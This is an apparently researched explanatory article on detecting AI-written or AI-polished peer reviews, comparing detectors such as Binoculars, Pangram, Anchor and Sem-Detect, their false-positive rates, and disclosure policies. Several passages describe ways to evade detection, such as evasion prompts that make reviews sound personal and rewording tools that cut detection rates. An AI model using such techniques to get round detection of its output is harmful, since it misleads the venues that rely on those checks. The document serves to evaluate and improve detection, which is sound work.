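Binoculars uses two related models. It divides the text's average surprisal (the log-likelihood with its sign reversed) by the average surprisal of one model's predictions under the other model. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text. Suppose a model-written review of an obscure paper has an average surprisal of 2.4. Its log-likelihood of −2.4 is below the threshold of −1.5 in the example above, so the log-likelihood test would miss it. But if many different words could plausibly follow at each point, the divisor might be 3.0. The ratio would then be 0.8, and Binoculars would flag the review at a threshold of 0.85.

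*Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) tested Binoculars with about that threshold on reviews generated with ChatPDF, a service that answers questions about uploaded files and relied on GPT-4o. ChatPDF reviewed papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. One prompt asked for a positive review, one for a negative review, and one left the verdict open. Binoculars flagged all 81,850 of these reviews. It also flagged 6 of the roughly 35,500 reviews that people submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The number rose to 217 of 28,028 reviews in 2024 and 327 of 46,748 in 2025. This increase is consistent with reviewers having started to use models, though nobody knows who wrote those reviews.

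Binoculars did far worse in other tests. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, also had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. At a false positive rate of about 1%, Binoculars caught only 45% of these reviews. The threshold in *Gen-Review* was stricter, wrongly flagging only about 0.02% of the older human reviews, so the gap must come from some difference between the two groups' model-written reviews. Yu and colleagues gave the model the conference's guidelines, the review form and the human reviewer's verdict, while ChatPDF may add its own instructions. Yet when Yu and colleagues tried prompts for different reviewer personalities, such as "nitpicky", their detection rates barely changed. A perfect score on one collection of model-written reviews is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the reviews a venue receives.

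### Learning from matched examples

Likelihood-based detectors need human reviews to set a threshold, but they don't learn from examples of model writing. Pangram and GPTZero, the two best-known commercial detectors, do learn from such examples. Their makers train a neural network on many texts whose origin they know, adjusting it step by step to assign each text to the right class. For a new text, the network computes a probability for each class, and the detector reports the most probable one. Both products have offered "human", "mixed" and "AI" as possible answers.

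If the human examples were mostly novels and the model examples mostly business emails, the classifier would learn to tell novels from emails. Pangram's developers avoid this by pairing each human text with a "synthetic mirror", a closely matching text written by a model, so that the classifier can't rely on subject or genre. They also search for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and train it further on those. GPTZero's developers train on human texts and the output of several models, but have not published the details.

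A classifier of this kind can pick up patterns that no one has thought to measure. Saha and colleagues found that both commercial products performed much better than the free likelihood-based detectors on reviews written by newer models. But an accused reviewer gets only a label, with no explanation of what in the review produced it.

### Counting features of style

A more transparent approach is to measure specific features of the text. Saha and colleagues computed 38 features of each review, including the share of verbs and abstract nouns, average sentence length, readability and the number of emotional words. Several features measure the range of the vocabulary. The type-token ratio, for instance, divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so a 400-word review that uses 220 different words has a ratio of 0.55. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio,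 so another version divides by the square root of the total instead, which gives $220/\sqrt{400} = 11$. A program called XGBoost then builds many small decision trees from the features and adds up their results to classify how the review was produced.

This classifier caught 99% of the reviews that models wrote from a basic prompt when its training data included reviews by the same models. The researchers then removed one model at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that model's reviews. In these tests, it caught only 45% of the reviews by Llama 3.1 70B, but 99% of those by GPT-5. Venues can't know in advance which new models reviewers will use, or whether those models will resemble the ones in the training data.

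Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, chose eight features that an editor could check by eye. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each feature from 0 to 1, and also wrote simple counting rules for editors without access to a model. One rule counts personal expressions such as "I think". A review with $s$ of them gets an impersonality score of $\max(0, 1 - s/3)$, which reaches zero at three expressions. Another rule counts references to particular pages, lines, figures or tables. Using Claude's scores, their best classifiers labelled 99.61% of the test reviews correctly, even though half the model-written reviews came from a prompt designed to evade detection.

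That figure probably reflects the test data more than reviewing in general. Most of the human texts had 100 to 300 words, while most of the model-written ones had 500 to 800. The researchers also count 5,458 human reviews from ICLR 2017, while Saha and colleagues count 1,303 in the same source, so many of the "reviews" may be other comments from the discussion. The evasion prompt told the models to sound personal, and the resulting reviews were much more personal than human ones. The average impersonality score was 0.41 for people, 0.89 for ordinary model-written reviews and about 0.05 for the evasive ones. A classifier could do well by flagging both extremes, and a reviewer whose prompt asked for a slightly less personal tone might escape detection.

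Light editing by a model is harder to detect by counting general style features. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in model-edited texts as in human writing, and "consequently" 21 times as often. None of the study's 14 general style features captures this difference, but a classifier that takes the words themselves as input can use it.

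### Comparing a review with what models write about the same paper

None of these detectors uses the manuscript, which a venue always has. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a review usually uploads the paper, so the paper's text affects which words the model is likely to produce. Saha and colleagues therefore computed the likelihood of the review with the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion placed before it. On reviews that newer models wrote from a basic prompt, this raised the log-likelihood test's detection rate from 46% to 60%, but Fast-DetectGPT's only from 72% to 75%. Adding the paper's text also made both detectors flag more AI-polished reviews.

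Yu and colleagues use the manuscript more directly. Their method, Anchor, has four steps:

1. A model writes a review of the submitted paper, the "anchor", from a generic prompt.
2. An embedding model turns the anchor and the review under test into two long lists of numbers, $a$ and $t$, which represent their meaning.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of the lists, $\cos(a,t) = \frac{a \cdot t}{\|a\|\,\|t\|}$, which is higher the more alike the texts are.
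4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, Anchor flags the review.

Since the venue doesn't know which model a reviewer might have used, Anchor can compare the review with anchors from several models and flag it if it is too similar to any of them.

The method works because models tend to make the same remarks about a paper. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews of five papers closely. Human reviewers usually referred to particular sections, tables or results, and often named earlier work that the authors had missed. GPT-4o's reviews were general, never pointed to specific related work and repeated much the same criticisms. In a further test with 6,000 reviews, telling models to avoid these habits made almost no difference to detection.

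For the main test, the researchers collected 788,984 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers. People wrote half of them and five models wrote the other half, although the paper's abstract describes all of them as AI-written. The researchers set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured detection on another, and the human reviews they used were all from before ChatGPT. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, Anchor detected 64% of the reviews by GPT-4o, 60% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 60% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binoculars, the best of the 18 existing detectors they tried, detected 17%, 62% and 44% respectively. At a target of 1%, Anchor detected 82% to 89%, depending on the model, and Binoculars detected 45% to 86%.

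Anchor performs much worse when a person supplies the ideas. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 condense 500 human reviews into bullet points and then write full reviews from the points alone. At the 1% threshold, Anchor flagged only 19% of these reviews. The rest count as misses if a venue bans all model use, but a venue that cares mainly about who judged the paper may be willing to let them pass.

Saha and colleagues had less success with a more elaborate version, which compared each review with 45 model-written reviews of the same paper, produced with three models and three prompts. On average, the similarity rose with the model's share of the work, but the ranges overlapped so much that many AI-polished reviews could not be distinguished from fully model-written ones. The researchers judged the method too unreliable for decisions about individual reviews.

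### Comparing claims instead of wording

A similarity score for a whole review mixes its opinions with its summary of the paper and its style. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) try to separate these in *Sem-Detect*. A model breaks the review into claims and sorts them into five types. The program drops restatements of the paper and general remarks, and keeps judgements, suggestions and questions. It then does the same for three reviews of the paper by different models that give the same overall score as the review under test.

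For each claim $c_i$ in the review, the program finds the most similar claim in any of the three reference reviews:

$$s_i = \max_{j}\,\max_{c \in C_j} \cos(\phi(c_i), \phi(c)).$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of claims in reference review $j$, and $\phi$ turns a claim into a list of numbers. The average of $s_i$ over all claims measures how similar the reviewer's points are to those a model would make. DeepSeek's review of one paper warned that the method might not cope with many parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised the same concern. The DeepSeek review's average was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the human reviews of that paper.

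This average is the most useful of nine features in Sem-Detect. Four others also describe the claims, and the remaining four measure how predictable the text is, including its Fast-DetectGPT score. A set of decision trees combines all nine and labels the review as human, refined by a model, or fully model-written. Both kinds of feature are necessary because the predictability features help separate untouched human reviews from refined ones, while the claim features separate refined reviews from those in which the model also supplied the opinions.

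Duarte and colleagues trained and tested the program on reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. They used 3,065 human reviews, 12,332 model-refined versions of those reviews, and 6,768 reviews written entirely by models. The detection rates below come from a simpler test with only human and fully model-written reviews.

| Detector | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
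|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Anchor | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| EditLens | 60.6% | 95.6% |
| Sem-Detect | 76.0% | 97.3% |

The figures in the middle column are imprecise. The researchers kept a fifth of the papers for testing, which leaves about 600 human reviews, and 0.1% of that is less than one. The threshold therefore depends on the few human reviews that look most like a model's. The researchers estimate the uncertainty at 11 percentage points for Sem-Detect and 16 for EditLens, so Sem-Detect's lead over EditLens may be due to chance. The weak results for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are clearer. The model-written test reviews came from Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3, all newer than the models that Yu and colleagues used.

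Sem-Detect also had an advantage because it was trained on reviews by the same four models that wrote the test reviews. In the harder task with three labels, it recognised 91% of fully model-written reviews from those models but only 67% from three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4. It labelled most of the reviews it missed as refined. Duarte and colleagues accept such misses to reduce false accusations, though the program also labelled 35% of untouched human reviews as refined. They expect the method to work less well if models begin to make original points about papers, because it relies on people having more unusual opinions than models.

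### Measuring how much a model changed

Many reviewers use a model for only part of the work. Pangram cites an OpenAI finding that two thirds of writing-related requests to ChatGPT ask it to change the user's own text. A detector that can only label a text "human" or "AI" cannot accurately describe such a text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) therefore train a program to estimate how much a model has edited a text.

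Some detectors estimate how heavily a model edited a text. To train one, developers have a model edit human texts, some lightly and others heavily. They then measure how much each edited text differs from its original, for example by calculating the share of its short word sequences that have a close match in the original, and use the result as the label. The detector learns to predict this label from the edited text alone, because a venue never sees the reviewer's first draft. Its score runs from 0 for fully human writing to 1 for fully model-generated writing.

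Pangram built version 3.0 of its detector, released in December 2025, on this method. It sorts texts into four categories: fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Pangram counts added details, restructuring and changes of tone as moderate assistance. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* reports that the detector scores each segment of a long document separately, so that it can identify texts that a person began and a model finished.

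Users must choose thresholds before they can act on a score, and their choices differ. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* treats EditLens scores below 0.16 as human and those above 0.63 as AI-generated. In a study of web pages, Pew Research Center counted any page scoring at least 0.2 as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

Different edits can also produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the total amount of editing as the product of scope and intensity. The total is 0.3 if a model completely rewrites 30% of a review, but it can also be 0.3 if the model changes every passage a little. MixDetect estimates the editing word by word to tell these cases apart, and its totals agree closely with EditLens scores (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94).

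A bigger difficulty for peer review is that the amount of editing doesn't show whose opinions a review contains. Duarte and colleagues note that a human review polished throughout by a model may get about the same EditLens score as one that a model wrote from scratch. They compared the two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. EditLens labelled 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as refined, while Sem-Detect labelled 5% as fully AI-generated and 61% as refined. Nobody knows the true figures, but a venue that punished reviewers based on the "fully AI-generated" label would accuse almost five times as many with EditLens as with Sem-Detect.

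### Resemblance without a guarantee

All these detectors infer who wrote a review from what it resembles, whether they compare words, style or claims. Unlike the watermark, they involve no random draw by the organisers, so nothing guarantees their false positive rates. The published rates were measured on past reviews and may not hold for new ones.

Even as measurements, these rates are much less precise than the watermark's. ICML 2026 received 53,000 reviews under its conservative policy. Binoculars would wrongly flag about nine out of that many honest reviews if it kept the error rate it had on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT. A detector that makes no mistakes on $n$ human reviews may still have a false positive rate of up to about $3/n$. A venue would therefore need about 1.6 billion human reviews without a false flag to show that a detector's rate is as low as the one in 530 million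 implied by ICML's watermark.

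## How often do text detectors accuse reviewers who followed the rules?

Text detectors have no guaranteed false positive rate, so researchers have to measure it on reviews when they know how each one was written. The rate depends heavily on the venue's rule. If reviewers may use a model only to polish their writing, a flag on an AI-polished review is a false positive, and detectors flag such reviews far more often than reviews written without a model.

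### A test with known answers

Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier for NeurIPS, ICLR and two computational linguistics conferences. They then had language models produce more reviews of the same 1,086 papers, with different amounts of human work:

- For the basic prompt, the model received the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines.
- The detailed prompt added published advice on how to review well.
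- For the expanded reviews, the model also received the main points of a human review, which it turned from 163 words into 679 on average.
- For the polished reviews, the model received only a human review and improved its grammar, flow and clarity.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 18,122 of these reviews, using one prompt per level. Five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote another 26,535 reviews of 158 of the papers, using at least four prompts per level. The full collection had 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 that the researchers put through a commercial rewording tool.

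The researchers tested three free detectors and two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero. For the commercial detectors, they counted only the label "AI" as an accusation and treated "Mixed" as "Human", which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. The table shows the percentage of reviews each detector flagged. Its model-written and polished reviews come from the five other models, whose reviews were harder to classify.

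| Detector | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Expanded | Polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Log-likelihood and Binoculars hardly ever flagged a polished review, but they missed more than half of the model-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT caught more model-written reviews but made the most mistakes on polished ones. Giving it the manuscript slightly improved its detection rate but doubled its error rate on polished reviews to 9.5%. Only the commercial detectors caught nearly all the model-written reviews.

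Whether the expanded reviews broke the rules depends on the venue's policy. Saha and colleagues treat them as breaches of a polishing-only rule because the model saw the paper and wrote most of the text. But a person supplied the main points, and at a venue that allows this, Pangram's flags on 92.6% of them would be wrongful accusations.

### Reviews written without a model

Pangram labelled none of the human reviews "AI" or even "Mixed". Even if the researchers had run it on all 3,499 human reviews, that result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.09%, or 64 wrongful flags in 75,000 reviews. The human reviews come from a public dataset, so both companies may have trained their detectors on them, in which case the results are too optimistic. Pangram itself estimates one false positive in 10,000 human texts.

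Tests on other kinds of writing also suggest that the false positive rate is low. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and a free detector. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, they used 1,992 human passages, including product reviews, news articles and résumés, and had four models write similar ones. They propose that institutions first decide what share of human writing they are willing to flag, then compare detectors under that limit. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives 0.5% as an example of such a limit and reports that only Pangram met the researchers' standard for all four models. A 0.5% rate means one mistake for a firm that screens 200 job applications, but 375 for a conference with 75,000 human reviews.

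Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The essays were 250 to 500 words long, similar in length to the reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection, which average about 350 words. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles up to 2022, the last of which closed a day after ChatGPT's release. It may have done better here than on Saha and colleagues' reviews because Isley and colleagues counted an essay only if GPTZero gave the "AI" label with high confidence, while Saha and colleagues accepted whichever label was most probable. A venue could also require high confidence, but it would then miss more model-written reviews.

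Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* reports a much smaller test, in which Pangram rated all of a sample of 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. A sample of that size can only rule out false positive rates above about 1%. Together, these tests make it unlikely that Pangram flags more than a few in a thousand people who write without a model.

### Why polished reviews set off detectors

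Detectors examine a review's wording, and a model that polishes a review replaces many of the reviewer's words with its own. One reviewer in the collection wrote, "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." The polished version reads, "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive." The opinion is the same, but Pangram labelled the original review as human-written and the polished one as "AI".

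Saha and colleagues tried to limit the models to polishing the reviews. They told the models to preserve the content, didn't show them the paper under review, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. They also checked by hand that the wrongly flagged reviews contained no new technical points.

Reviewers who follow the same rule can run very different risks of being flagged, depending on which model they use to polish their reviews. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those by Qwen3 30B. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen3.

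Some of these flags are correct by the detector's own definition. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI" label covers human text that a model has rewritten. A polishing-only rule allows such rewriting, so a venue with that rule would punish permitted use if it treated the label as proof of a breach.

Reviewers are unlikely to take all the precautions that the researchers took. When the researchers attached the manuscript, left out the instruction to preserve content or set a generous word limit, the models often added points of their own. In one case, a model asked to polish a review added demands for ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews from these careless prompts "AI". A reviewer accused in this way meant to follow the rule but submitted criticisms that a model had made up, so it is debatable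 whether the accusation is false. The researchers advise reviewers to tell the model explicitly not to add content, and to check the result.

They also accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They conclude that a polishing-only rule may be enforceable for edits of this kind, but with a sample of only 100, the true rate of "AI" labels could be as high as 3%, about the same as for reviews polished by chatbots. When they told models to use British English and short sentences and to avoid semicolons and dashes, Pangram still labelled 2.4% of the polished reviews "AI".

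### What a 3% error rate means for a large conference

NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Suppose that at a conference this size, models wrote 20% of the reviews, people wrote 40% and polished them with a model, and people wrote the other 40% unaided. If Pangram flags 97% of the 15,000 model-written reviews, it correctly flags 14,550. If it also flags 3.1% of the 30,000 polished reviews, it wrongly flags 930, or 6% of all flagged reviews.

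More generally, let $g$, $p$ and $h$ be the shares of generated, polished and human reviews, $d$ the detection rate, and $f_p$ and $f_h$ the false positive rates for polished and human reviews. The share of accusations that are wrongful is

$$\frac{p f_p + h f_h}{g d + p f_p + h f_h}.$$

The next table applies this formula to other mixes, using a detection rate of 96% for GPTZero.

| Generated / polished / human | Correct accusations, Pangram | Wrongful accusations, Pangram | Wrongful share, Pangram | Wrongful share, GPTZero |
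|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% / 70% | 14,550 | 233 | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 14,550 | 930 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 14,550 | 1,628 | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| 5% / 40% / 55% | 3,638 | 930 | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| 1% / 40% / 59% | 728 | 930 | 56.1% | 67.0% |

The number of reviewers Pangram wrongly accuses depends on how many polish their reviews, not on how many cheat. If the threat of punishment deters most cheats, Pangram will still accuse the same number of honest reviewers, and they will make up a larger share of the accused. Most accusations are wrong once there are more than about 31 polished reviews for every generated one.

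The 3.1% is an average over the five polishing models. If every reviewer in the 40% polished with GPT-5, Pangram would produce about 150 wrongful accusations instead of 930. If they all used Qwen3, it would produce about 1,650.

Saha and colleagues call polishing-only rules unenforceable at present because hundreds of reviewers who did what the rule allows would still be accused of misconduct. This would happen even if the "Mixed" label were ignored, which is the most lenient way to use the commercial detectors' verdicts.

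A venue could instead treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. ICLR 2026 used detection software as a first filter and passed suspicious reviews on to area chairs. This works when the review contains something anyone can check, such as an invented reference. Otherwise the area chair has to judge the prose, which people don't do very well. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate how likely it was that a model had written each essay. In about 70% of pairs, the officers gave the higher rating to the essay that GPTZero had classified as model-written, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

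### Can a better detector tell polishing from writing?

Saha and colleagues also trained a neural network on the text of the reviews. When tested on models in its training data, it caught nearly all the reviews they had written or expanded and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of those they had polished. Like the style classifier, it was less reliable on models missing from that data. When the researchers left out Qwen3, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen3 had polished. When they left out Llama 3.1 70B, it missed up to 14% of the reviews Llama had written or expanded.

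In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested newer detectors on the same reviews. Pruthi had also worked on the earlier study. The team built the detectors for mathematical papers, and one of them, also called SnapJudge, reads an image of the page instead of the extracted text. With thresholds meant to flag only one in 20,000 human passages, the detectors flagged none of the 468 human reviews and at least 96% of the model-written ones. They also flagged about 17% to 42% of the polished reviews.

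With a stricter threshold, SnapJudge flagged fewer polished reviews but also missed more model-written ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 5% of the polished reviews, it caught only 66% of the model-written reviews in the harder set. At a limit of 1% it caught 12%, and when it flagged no polished reviews it caught 0.5%. SnapJudge scored many polished reviews as high as reviews that a model had written from scratch.

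The detectors did much better after the team added "AI-polished" as a separate label and trained them on examples of it. In the harder set, the new image version of SnapJudge caught 96.5% of the model-written reviews and labelled only 0.4% of the polished ones as generated. The text version caught 97.9% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the polished ones. In the example with 20% generated and 40% polished reviews, the image version would make about 120 wrongful accusations and 14,475 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of the accused would be innocent.

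This result weakens the case that nobody can enforce a polishing-only rule, but it may not hold for the reviews people actually submit. The polished examples came from a single request to improve a finished text. When Huang and colleagues ran the new detectors on recent scientific papers, the detectors labelled at most 1.1% of the passages in any month as polished and up to 31.1% as generated. The researchers suspect that people now commonly let models do more than polish. Real polishing, perhaps over several rounds and with the paper attached, may also look more like generated text than the examples do, in which case the true rate of wrongful accusations would be higher than 0.4%. For now, the team's public demonstration merges "polished" with "human" and reports only text it classifies as generated.

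All these results come from models that reviewers may no longer use. While Huang and colleagues were finishing their paper, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The team had each model write 100 missing prose passages for mathematical papers and gave the extracted text to Pangram 4. Pangram labelled about 12% of the passages "AI" and about another 10% "Mixed". Reviews may be easier to detect than passages written to match the surrounding paper. But if the detection rate for reviews fell to 12% and the false positive rate for polished ones stayed at 3.1%, 34% of the accusations in the same example would be wrongful. The false positive rate might well fall too, since Pangram already flags fewer reviews polished by GPT-5 than by most of the other models.

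Retraining helps detectors recognize text from new models. After the team added 1,150 passages by the two new models to the training data, SnapJudge's detection rate for prose rose from 22% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and from 27% to 60% for Claude Opus 5.5. Reviewers can use a new model on the day it comes out, so a detector will usually be somewhat out of date.

### A no-use rule fits the detectors better

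If a venue bans all use of models, it is correct to flag a review that a model only polished. The organisers can also act on the "Mixed" label. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram did not flag any human review or label one "Mixed", so most of the wrongful accusations in the example above would disappear.

However, Pangram would miss many breaches. It labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", so out of 30,000 polished reviews it would catch about 7,600 and miss about 22,400. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human" and would miss about 3,150, but it would also accuse at least 300 of the 30,000 reviewers who used no model. Saha and colleagues regard undetected polishing as a minor violation, but a venue that punished only a quarter of the people who polish would be enforcing its rule very unevenly.

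Acting on "Mixed" labels can also catch reviewers whom a no-use rule excuses. ICML's conservative policy excused inadvertent use through spelling checkers and similar tools. Pangram labelled 11 of the 100 reviews corrected with Grammarly "Mixed", but these reviews included every suggested correction, which is an extreme case.

Tools that reword text to avoid detection widen the difference between the rules. In the easier set, the share of fully model-written reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6% after rewording. It labelled another 48.2% "Mixed", so under a no-use rule it would still catch 92.8%. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 86.7%, and the free detectors caught none of the reworded reviews.

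Rewording can also increase an honest reviewer's risk of a false accusation. A reviewer who has polished a review as the rules allow may run it through a rewording tool for fear of being falsely accused. GPTZero labelled 65.6% of these reworded reviews "AI", compared with 3% before the rewording. Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

### When the same person is flagged again and again

Conferences apply penalties per reviewer, and a reviewer at a large conference may write about five reviews. If someone polishes all five and each has an independent 3.1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.969^5$, or 14.6%. Of 6,000 such reviewers, about 870 would face an accusation. Requiring two flagged reviews before acting would reduce this to about 54.

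The calculation changes if the errors depend on a reviewer's writing style. Suppose the detector flags every review polished by 3.1% of these reviewers and none by the others. The average error rate is the same, but now 186 people have all five reviews flagged. The rule that was supposed to protect them fails, and their five flags look like overwhelming evidence. The actual pattern of errors is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the published averages don't show where.

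Saha and colleagues raise the same uncertainty about papers. The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026 desk-rejected 178 submissions after Pangram flagged large parts of them. A paper contains many passages, so if Pangram's errors on them were independent, it would rarely flag most of a paper that a language model had only polished. But Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style may cause errors throughout a paper, and they cannot tell from the short reviews they studied whether it does.

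To measure whether a detector repeatedly flags the same people, researchers need several texts by each person. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested detectors on five passages by each of 99 authors and cautioned that passages by the same author are not fully independent. An audit like this could report how many authors a detector flags more than once, which would be more useful to a conference than the overall percentage of passages flagged.

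For now, the evidence about individuals is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written professionally for more than 20 years. When a prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, she replied that she had written it herself, but she did not press the issue because she considered the job minor. She has since changed her writing style. Agreement among several detectors may be weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors that respond to the same features of a person's prose will tend to make the same mistake.

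The amount of text scanned also matters. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI-written, but rated both the entire essay of about 5,000 words and smaller pieces of that section as 100% human. DeBoer says he wrote the whole essay without a model. Nobody can confirm that, but the verdicts contradict each other whoever wrote the text. A typical review is about as long as the flagged section. Organisers could therefore get different results if they scan each field of the review form separately than if they scan the whole review.

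A detector's verdict on the same text can also change over time. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes a writer who found that Pangram rated an article 100% AI-generated, although a research team's database listed it as "mixed". Jenna Russell, lead author of the team's paper, replied that they report overall trends and don't accuse anyone. Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice, so it tested fixed versions. A venue that punishes people would have to do the same, or an accused reviewer could not reproduce the result.

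### Reviewers who write in a second language

Earlier research found that detectors flag people who write in a second language more often. This may be because these writers rely on a smaller vocabulary and more stock phrases, and some detectors look for predictable words. Isley and colleagues found no evidence in the admissions essays that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. They also found no difference for applicants who had submitted scores from the English tests TOEFL or IELTS. GPTZero flagged so few essays from before ChatGPT that any difference between the groups could only have been small.

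This is good evidence that at least one current detector, used cautiously, no longer has a large bias against second-language writers who work unaided. But it covers only one detector and applicants to a single programme, whose English may be better than average. It also leaves out text that a model has polished, where most wrongful flags occur.

Reviewers with weaker English have more reason to polish their reviews with a language model, and ACL Rolling Review allows paraphrasing mainly for their benefit. Suppose that 80% of second-language reviewers and 30% of native speakers use a model this way. If Pangram flags 3.1% of polished reviews, whoever wrote them, it will wrongly flag about 2.5% of the reviews by second-language writers and 0.9% of those by native speakers. Second-language reviewers would then be almost three times as likely to be falsely accused, even though the detector in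 this example has no bias.

Some reviewers may also write in their own language and translate their reviews with software. Saha and colleagues had no collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated English reviews into German, Chinese and Japanese and back, using Google Translate in one direction and DeepL in the other. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the translated reviews "AI" in every combination, and 4.5% in one. Translating twice changes the wording more than translating once, so these rates may be too high for reviewers who translate only once, from their own language into English. The researchers believe that a polishing-only rule should allow such translation, but conferences have not taken an explicit position.

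## Will reviewers say so if asked?

Hidden instructions and text detectors both infer model use from the finished review. A venue can also ask the reviewer, who knows whether they used a model and what for. It can require a declaration with each review, which the organisers can use as evidence against the reviewer, or run an anonymous survey afterwards, in which nobody has a paper rejected for answering honestly.

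ICML 2026 asked reviewers about model use both on the review form and in an anonymous survey. On the form, reviewers affirmed that they had followed the rule on models, but 22.5% of the conservative-policy reviewers in the survey said they had used one. Some may have done so only after submitting the form, for example to deal with the authors' reply. But the most common uses, polishing text and understanding the paper, normally come earlier, so many of these reviewers had probably affirmed something untrue.

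### What a duty to declare involves

ICLR based its 2026 disclosure duty on its Code of Ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions to their work. The conference may reject the work of anyone who breaks the code, so in principle a reviewer who had a model correct their grammar and didn't mention it could have their own submissions rejected. The duty also applied to area chairs.

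In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. Its specific threats to reviewers concerned false statements in their reviews, so a reviewer who hid a model's help with an accurate review probably had little to fear.

ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers that year. Pangram (2025) estimated that models had generated 21% of the reviews, but a detector cannot show how many of those reviewers declared using a model. Some reviewers certainly do not disclose it. Demetrio and colleagues received reviews that a conference's program chairs investigated and confirmed were model-written, which the reviewers had not disclosed.

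According to Kim and colleagues, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) had the same rule as ICLR in 2026, and it covered even cosmetic use. Many venues that allow polishing don't ask about it. At QIP, the programme committee sees each declaration and can consider it when discussing the review.

For 2027, ICLR requires reviewers who use a model to declare it and to submit their original assessment and their full exchange with the model, including every prompt. The organisers may use this material, along with detectors, to look for errors that the model introduced. This makes declarations easier to check, but reviewers who declare model use have to do more work, and give the organisers more evidence to use against them, than those who say nothing.

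### How many reviewers declare use

The JAMA Network's medical journals have asked every reviewer about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, examined the answers at 13 of these journals from September 2023 to May 2025. Reviewers declared AI use most often at *JAMA Network Open*, in 0.9% of reviews, and *JAMA Psychiatry*, in 0.8%. Among reviewers from the UK, the share was 2.7%.

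Perlis and colleagues suspect underreporting, and suggest that so few reviewers disclosed AI use because the journals' guidance forbids such use. Under such guidance, a reviewer who answers "yes" admits to breaking the rules. Authors at the same journals declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, and the share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the study period. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply* reports later author disclosure rates of up to 6% and notes that people may disagree about which uses they need to disclose.

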